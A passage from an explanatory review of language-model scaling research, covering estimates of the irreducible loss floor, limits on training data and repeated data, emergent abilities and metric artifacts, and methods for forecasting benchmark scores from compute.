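The estimate of irreducible loss also depends on which formula is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two formulas on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gives a large irreducible loss, while a newer one called Farseer gives a value near zero. The paper's argument for the near-zero value is that any sufficiently long passage in a finite dataset is unique, so it fully determines the next token. That is true only for a predictor that has already seen the dataset. The loss is measured on unseen text, where the next token can be uncertain even after a long context.

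Context length is another reason estimates of the floor differ. A reader who has seen only the previous ten words of a novel can't predict the next word as well as one who has read the whole chapter up to that point. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) examines measurements of loss at different context lengths, and for the Qwen and Llama models, loss was still falling at the longest contexts measured. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore splits the floor into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it can't. Adding parameters or training tokens changes neither part, but giving a model a longer context or relevant documents could lower its loss below a floor estimated for shorter contexts.

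Floors, like losses, can't be compared if they were measured on different texts or with different tokenizers. For example, MAI-Base-2's loss of about 0.80 is far below both Chinchilla estimates but doesn't disprove either. The 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues conjectured in 2020 is close to the Chinchilla estimate of 1.69 only by coincidence, because the two teams used different text and vocabularies of about 50,000 and 32,000 tokens.

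Measuring loss per byte of text removes the effect of the tokenizer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. That floor is 1.36 nats per token for a tokenizer that averages 4.3 bytes per token, and 0.95 for one that averages 3 bytes. At 4.3 bytes per token, the range spans 0.32 nats per token, more than twice the gap between the two Chinchilla estimates, so researchers can't yet say with much precision how close today's models are to the floor, even on ordinary web text.

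### Running out of text

Loss could also level off if the supply of new text stops growing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts poor text for less and allows for training on good text several times. If trends at the time continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

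MAI-Base-2 trained on 50 trillion tokens, a sixth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. How soon a developer reaches the limit depends heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model that used 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 30 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. At 400 tokens per active parameter, a ratio more typical of recent open models, a model trained on the same number of tokens would need about 1.4 times GPT-6 Astra's compute.

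Running out of new text wouldn't immediately stop loss from falling. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term B/D^β would stop shrinking, but larger models would still reduce the size term. With the refitted constants, the data term is only about 0.01 nats at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.08 for the Chinchilla model. By that calculation, a shortage of text would leave average loss very close to the floor. But this is a long extrapolation, because 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the largest dataset in the runs used to fit the formula. Average loss is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts text on specialist subjects covered by only a few documents.

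Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. They fitted a formula in which each repetition adds less than the one before. By that formula, four passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over a dataset 3.7 times the size, so a few repetitions are nearly as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth as much as a dataset 10.6 times the size, 40 passes as much as one 15.2 times the size, and no number of passes is worth more than one about 16.4 times the size.

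Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argue that repetition can be worse than useless if the model is too large. Their formula separates D, the number of unique examples, from T, the total number of examples that the model processes:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the formula never gives a higher loss. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks only with more unique data. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this formula therefore gives a fixed dataset a best model size, beyond which the lowest achievable loss rises even with unlimited compute.

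Bryant and Liu fitted their formula and five others to nine sets of runs, including five published sets of language models. They held back about a tenth of each set, either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data, which made 18 tests. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of them, and the next best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large. For the published runs on repeated text, the Chinchilla formula missed the losses of the highest-compute runs by about 9 percent and the 2023 formula by about 8 percent, and the new formula did better than both. But one of the two tests where it didn't have the lowest error was on the highest-compute runs of the researchers' own language model trained on repeated text, the kind of case they designed the formula for. The formula also has eight constants to fit, compared with five in Chinchilla's.

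Liu considers the data limit less serious. In Liu's theory, loss falls with the number of training steps, and new text helps mainly by giving an accurate signal at each step. Once a dataset is large, varied and clean enough, extra steps should keep lowering loss without new text. The results of Muennighoff and colleagues support this for the first few passes over the data, but not for dozens. Liu's view might still hold for datasets far larger than the ones they tested, but nobody has shown that.

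### Better data instead of more data

The supply of text matters less if developers can get more out of each token. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the contribution of better data. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The last is Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on a much larger web crawl and keeps the text that a trained classifier rates most likely to improve a model.

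With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data matched the old data's performance using 12.0 times less compute. The newer recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were nearly independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or nearly 1.9 per year.

Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one training dataset isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different ones. Their result therefore shows that better data raises task scores for a given amount of compute, but not that it lowers the loss curve, let alone changes its exponent.

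The experiment was also tiny, with a largest budget about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's. Patel and Han expect careful selection of training text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which can do more harm than including weaker text. They add that the 3.7 figure understates the value of better recipes, because many advances in network design were meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in an experiment on small models.

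Filtering can only improve a fixed collection of text so far. Synthetic data, which models generate, could add to that collection. AI companies already use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace human text without making models worse. If it can't, they argue, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this. They also mention a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated AI researchers could speed up work on data. Much of that work consists of training models on different datasets and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do themselves.

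## Why can a smooth fall in loss produce a sudden rise and then a plateau in task scores?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as compute grows, yet its score on a particular task can stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases and defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most of the cases use few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples and then must answer a new question without further training.

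| Task | First model clearly above chance | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
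| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These figures locate the jumps only roughly, because they depend on which models existed. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of 13 in compute, with no version between them.

A flat curve can be misleading. On the Word in Context task, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design, used about eight times as much compute, and beat chance.

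Wei and colleagues think the scale at which an ability emerges can change. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also warn that an ability could emerge and then plateau below the desired level. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet improved.

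### Ten tokens in a row

Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a model's loss on these tokens is 0.5 nats each, and it falls with an exponent of 0.15:

ℓ = 0.5·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.15)

A sum has only one right answer, so the loss on it can fall to zero. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so at a loss of ℓ per token, the model gets one token right with probability e^(−ℓ) and all ten tokens of the answer right with probability e^(−10ℓ).

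| Compute (FLOP) | Loss per answer token | One token right | All ten right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.50 | 61 percent | 0.7 percent | 3.9 |
| 10²² | 0.25 | 78 percent | 8 percent | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.13 | 88 percent | 28 percent | 1.2 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.06 | 94 percent | 53 percent | 0.6 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.03 | 97 percent | 73 percent | 0.3 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss. Single-token accuracy improves by less each time. The score for whole answers starts near zero, gains 25 points as compute increases from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, and then rises more slowly, although the model itself doesn't change abruptly at any point.

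Longer answers move the curve to the right. With these numbers, a 20-token answer needs about 100 times as much compute as a 10-token answer to reach the same score. GPT-3's results fit this pattern, since only the larger model could do the longer sums.

The example assumes that every token and every question is equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so their average score rises more gradually. One error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

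At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, a model would have about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The models did worse because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and making the models bigger didn't fix this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also reports that steps a model can do become harder inside a longer task. Multiplying accuracies from a short test will therefore tend to overestimate the score on a long one, unless the model can notice and correct its mistakes.

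### Super-linear on which axis?

Over most of the ten-token curve, the score grows no faster than compute, even though the curve looks explosive. From 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, compute increases 100-fold and the score only 12-fold.

A 1 percent increase in compute lowers the total loss on the answer, 10ℓ, by 0.15 percent, which raises the score by 0.15 × 10ℓ percent. That is more than 1 percent only if 10ℓ is above 6.7, which means a score below e^(−6.7), or about 0.13 percent. This limit on the score is the same for an answer of any length. So this curve does have a super-linear phase, but only at scores that most tests would record as zero. For a score to climb from 2 to 40 percent with ten times the compute, the loss on the answer would have to fall with an exponent of 0.63, about four times the one assumed here.

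A common formula for an S-curve makes the same point more generally:

s = C^b / (C^b + K^b)

Here s is the score at compute C, K is the compute at which the score reaches 50 percent, and b sets the steepness of the curve. The odds of a right answer, s/(1 − s), equal (C/K)^b. They rise from 1/9 at a score of 10 percent to 9 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase that takes 81^(1/b) times the compute. At any point on the curve, 1 percent more compute raises the score by about b(1 − s) percent of its current value. The score can therefore grow proportionally faster than compute only if b is above 1, and only until s reaches 1 − 1/b.

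| b | Compute needed to go from 10 to 90 percent | Where the score outpaces compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43 million times | nowhere |
| 0.5 | 6,600 times | nowhere |
| 1 | 81 times | nowhere |
| 2 | 9 times | below 50 percent |
| 4 | 3 times | below 75 percent |

With b = 0.5, each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, right from the start. But graphs of scores usually show compute on a logarithmic axis. If that axis runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁸ FLOP, the climb from 10 to 90 percent would take up less than four of the ten divisions and look like a sudden takeoff. The ten-token curve is shallower still, and going from 10 to 90 percent on it takes about 850 million times the compute.

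Some real jumps seem to have been super-linear. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. If we rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero, Gopher's 60 percent becomes 47. Gopher used about 50 times as much compute as the models near 10²² FLOP, which Wei and colleagues report did no better than guessing. If the score had risen only in proportion to compute, those smaller models would have had a rescaled score of 0.9, or 25.7 percent before rescaling. If they scored below that, the score rose faster than compute, and b was about 1.2 or more. But 25.7 percent is only 0.7 points above guessing, and random variation alone moves a score near 25 percent by about 0.4 points on a test of MMLU's size.

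MMLU answers are a single letter, so the multiplication of token probabilities can't explain this rise.

### Why the curve flattens at the top

A percentage score can't go above 100. If we extend the ten-token example, the score reaches 85 percent at 10³⁰ FLOP and 92 percent at 10³². The share of wrong answers goes from 27 to 15 to 8 percent, falling by nearly half with each hundredfold increase in compute. The score levels off even though the loss keeps falling along the same power law.

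Faulty questions lower the real ceiling. If the answer key is wrong for 5 percent of the questions, a model that knows everything will score about 95. The observed score is then

g + (c − g)·s

where g is the score from guessing, c is the ceiling, and s is the S-curve above. On a four-option test with this many errors, the whole curve has to fit between 25 and 95 percent. Near the top, small gains mean more than they seem to. Going from 90 to 93 percent removes 60 percent of the mistakes that a model could still correct.

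Usually nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling is, so Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the best score so far as a stand-in. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically tied and close to that ceiling, and stagnated if the models are tied for some other reason, such as a shared weakness. A new kind of model could end stagnation, though the researchers admit the two are often hard to tell apart. They found nearly half of 60 text benchmarks saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, while having experts write or select them seemed to help.

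The "nearly half" figure depends on a debatable choice. The researchers compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the random error in their scores, but they calculate that error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. This keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it also makes models much more likely to count as tied. For example, if the best model scores 92 percent on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90, the test gets 0.93 on their saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, and is rated "very high". With the real number of questions, it gets 0.09, which is rated "low". When the researchers used the real number for every benchmark, fewer than a fifth stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

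One way around the ceiling is to lengthen the task instead of counting right answers on short ones. Sinha and colleagues work out how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Here p is the accuracy per step, which they assume is constant for this calculation, and s is the required chance of success. For s = 50 percent, H is 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. The last improvement would look like a plateau on a test of single steps, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

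In the ten-token example, a model gets answers of length 0.69/ℓ tokens right half the time. This length doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute, from 1.4 tokens at 10²⁰ FLOP to 22 at 10²⁸, so the same model shows no sudden rise or plateau on this measure.

### Does the metric create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their main explanation is that a smooth fall in loss becomes a steep rise in score when every token has to be right, as in the ten-token example. They add that a very low score can look like zero on a small test, and that having few large models leaves gaps in the curve. In the example, the model at 10²⁰ FLOP has a true score of 0.7 percent, but it would have about an even chance of getting every question wrong on a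 100-question test.

They tested the idea on 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. For answers four or five digits long, the share of correct answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure the improvement was smooth, as in the last column of the ten-token table. With a much larger set of questions, even the smallest model beat chance on ordinary accuracy, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as predicted by multiplying the per-token probabilities.

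Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the cases on Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities used one of two metrics. One is exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other gives full credit if the model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question the highest probability, and none otherwise. When the team replaced the second metric with the Brier score for LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right ones.

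Finally, they created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images make steadily smaller errors as they grow. If we count only the images whose error is below a chosen cutoff, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters improve smoothly on single characters, but their scores jump if we count only sequences in which they classify every character correctly.

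These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities. They also point out that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family (about 90,000 by their counts of each) that a few jumps would probably appear by chance.

One reply is that people need fully correct answers. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Edit distance improves smoothly, but few users would pay for an answer that is two tokens away from correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but improves steadily on a finer one. That depends on what "emergent" means. If it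 means that a model suddenly becomes useful, the jump is real. If it means that something in the model changed abruptly, or that nobody could have predicted the jump, the 2023 experiments are good evidence against many of the reported cases.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04, while that of the most likely wrong answer rises from 0.03 to 0.05. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the model still gets the question wrong. Even if the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, we can't predict from it alone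 when it will overtake the others.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps by plotting task scores against pretraining loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

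On 8 of 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems.

For the two exams, the team checked whether the metric caused the bend. The probability of the right answer also began to improve only near a loss of 2.2. The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell earlier, but it can fall without a model learning the material. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every option a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75, although neither is any better than chance at picking the right answer. A score must be below 0.75 to beat guessing, and the models reached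 that only after the bend.

Du and colleagues suspect the same problem in the 2023 LaMDA results. By their calculation, only the largest model did better than guessing. But they had to assume how the earlier team had scaled its Brier scores, so this part of their reply is weaker than their own experiment.

A small error in estimating the loss at which an ability appears can cause a large error in estimating the compute it requires. Under the invented law used earlier, L = 1.7 + 1.8·(C/10¹⁸)^(−0.15), the loss reaches 2.2 at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but reaching 2.1 takes more than four times as much compute. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about when the ability would arrive if the threshold could be anywhere between those two values.

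The figure of 2.2 applies only to that training text and tokenizer, but the broader finding has some independent support. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that, on a toy problem, models of different sizes acquired an ability at nearly the same loss, although the smallest model deviated slightly in one test. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities despite differences in size, design and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same.

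Nobody has shown that the thresholds are fixed properties of the tasks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that extra training on a task shifts the point at which the ability appears. By measuring this shift, the researchers could predict that point using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. They don't know whether the extra training speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has.

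### The role of luck

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers many times at each size with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

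Depending on the random seed, a training run can land in a failing cluster of scores or a successful one, so the same task can produce either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line. If a small model lands in the failing cluster and the next size up lands in the successful one, a graph of those two runs shows a jump. With other seeds, the same model sizes give the nearly straight line. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the average over all runs rose more smoothly.

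The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. The researchers also found one real threshold, in depth. No run succeeded below a minimum number of layers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at that minimum. The threshold came at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded, so a graph of single runs would put it in the wrong place.

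To test real language models without full training runs, the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values, then trained the models further on mixes of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the text, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because the model hadn't learned to reply with one of the listed options, and the other scored at least 25 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25 percent or better.

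This suggests an explanation for the steep rise on MMLU that doesn't involve long answers. A model may have learned many of the facts but get no credit for them until it learns the multiple-choice format, and then get credit for all of them at once. Learning the format would be one of the either-or skills in Michaud and colleagues' theory. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from resetting two parts of a trained model rather than training a new one, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see how much its abilities vary.

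Other recent work also finds changes that a smoother metric doesn't remove. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including its vocabulary and word lengths, shifted at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from following a single model through training, so it shows that a model can learn something suddenly but doesn't show that an ability appears suddenly as models get bigger.

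Many tasks don't follow an S-curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Some of these results may reflect the experiment more than the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but showed one in another group that covered a wider range of losses.

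## How well can task scores be forecast from compute?

Most researchers forecast a large model's task scores in two steps, because its loss alone doesn't show what it will be able to do. They first predict the loss from the model's compute, or from its parameters and tokens. They then use other models' losses and scores to estimate what score goes with that loss.

### From compute to loss to score

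The loss in the middle is often the loss on the correct answers to the test's own questions, not on general text. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, divide it by the length of the answer in bytes, so that differences between tokenizers matter less. They predict this loss, L, from parameters and tokens with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for general text, and convert it to a score, s, with an S-curve:

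s = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can add to it, L₀ is the loss at which the model has added half of a, and k sets how steep the curve is.

The effect of an error in the forecast loss on the forecast score depends on where the model falls on this curve. A hypothetical multiple-choice test with four options might have b = 25 percent, a = 75 percent, L₀ = 0.8 and k = 10, with a forecast loss that is always 0.03 too high.

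| True loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26.3 percent | 26.0 percent | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 62.5 percent | 56.9 percent | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 98.7 percent | 98.2 percent | 0.5 |

The same mistake throws the forecast off by 5.6 points in the middle of the score range and by almost nothing at either end. A forecast can therefore look excellent because the model was sure to score near the floor or the ceiling.

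In experiments by Bhagia and colleagues, predicting loss first and then predicting the task score from that loss was still more accurate than predicting the score directly from parameters and tokens. The two-step forecasts were off by about 4 points on average, while the direct forecasts were off by more than 30.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI forecast how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. For each problem, the team estimated the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that produce a working program. They then fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate:

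−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

This method has no separate loss step, but the quantity on the left behaves like a loss. In the ten-token example, it would equal 10ℓ, the total loss on the answer.

OpenAI registered the forecast before training finished, using only information from before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group and called that forecast very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI gives no error figures.

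The score people quote is the average pass rate, which also differs from an average of logarithms. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have an average pass rate of 50 percent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30 percent. The power law alone could not have predicted GPT-4's eventual score of 67 percent on HumanEval.

OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline in performance.

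Meta used both steps for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and used them to predict its 405-billion-parameter model's loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The 405-billion-parameter model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small model. To convert loss to a score, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so this second step extrapolated across only about a 45-fold increase in compute. Meta reports that the forecast was slightly too low but doesn't say by how much.

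ARC Challenge scores were easy to forecast. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3 percent a year earlier, so a model of similar strength was probably on the flat top of the S-curve, where an error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score. Meta also published this comparison for only one benchmark.

### Predicting larger models from small ones

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on more tasks and reported the errors. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. From these they predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 80 times as much compute as the largest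 ladder run, and the 13-billion-parameter model about 200 times as much.

The forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores on four of eight tasks. The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, including two tasks that the researchers left out of the eight because they were noisy. The noise column shows how much a small model's loss varied across its last ten saved copies.

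| Task | Noise in loss | Error in loss | Error in score, given the true loss | Error in score, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 0.3 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 2.0 percent | 2.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 4.3 percent | 4.7 percent | 2.0 percent |
| MMLU | 0.0026 | 1.3 percent | 0.3 percent | 1.3 percent |
| ARC Challenge | 0.0037 | 7.0 percent | 7.6 percent | 16.9 percent |
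| ARC Easy | 0.0045 | 13.3 percent | 4.5 percent | 9.4 percent |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 1.3 percent | 8.2 percent | 10.6 percent |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 11.7 percent | 1.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| BoolQ (left out) | 0.0068 | 11.4 percent | 4.3 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Winogrande (left out) | 0.0115 | 4.5 percent | 23.7 percent | 8.9 percent |

The four tasks with the least noise in their loss all have final errors of 2 percent or less. Across the ten tasks, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. A developer can measure the noise on a small model, so it gives some warning before the large run about which forecasts may be unreliable.

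An accurate final score forecast can also be luck. For BoolQ, the loss forecast was off by 11.4 percent and the score curve by 4.3 percent, but the two errors nearly canceled out. The errors from the same two steps added up for ARC Challenge.

The MMLU forecast uses a different format from the scores that developers usually publish. In the usual format, the model sees the options and answers with a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. The ladder models were too small for this, so Bhagia and colleagues instead took the option whose full text had the lowest loss as the model's answer. The forecast therefore leaves out the steep rise in scores that comes from learning the usual format, which is the rise a developer would most like to foresee.

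Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast an average over 17 tasks. They used the loss on general web text and a simpler curve for the error rate:

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. The curve gets steeper as loss falls and never flattens, so it can describe only the lower part of an S-curve.

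The researchers forecast the performance of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, and repeated the test with three sets of training text. Their forecasts of the average error rate were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.9 percent. Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. For example, forecasts for HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short description, were off by 26 to 82 percent.

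Bhagia and colleagues found HellaSwag scores among the easiest to forecast, using the task's own loss and an S-curve. So a score's predictability depends on the method as well as the task.

### Forecasts across many existing models

Training a ladder costs money and each one applies to a single recipe, so some researchers use existing public models instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, mention earlier work by Finnveden and by Owen, who used straight lines and S-curves to extrapolate benchmark scores from pretraining loss or measures of compute.

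Task scores are hard to forecast from compute because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of it. Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by relating compute to a few general abilities, and those abilities to scores. They collected the results of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. They then looked for weighted averages of the benchmarks that accounted for most of the differences between models. One such average, which reflects a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Two more, which mostly reflect reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

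If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's levels on these factors, its score s on some other task follows

log(s/(1 − s)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

and within a family, each factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

Sᵢ = νᵢ + θᵢ·log C

α and β vary by task but not by model family, while ν and θ vary by family. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the general factor by 0.52 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in Pythia. For a single family, the two equations combine to give the S-curve in which the odds of a correct answer grow as a power of compute.

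To test this, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks from the list of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues had compiled. For the two arithmetic tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many models below it were already near perfect. These are the typical errors, in points:

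| Task | Forecast from compute alone | Forecast from the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The factors also predicted GPT-4's performance from that of weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many rounds. The typical error was 1.5 points on one collection and 6 on the other, though there were very few held-out models. In May 2024 the team published its curves for the emergent tasks and committed to checking them against future models. Four months later it reported that the curves had held up on 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model.

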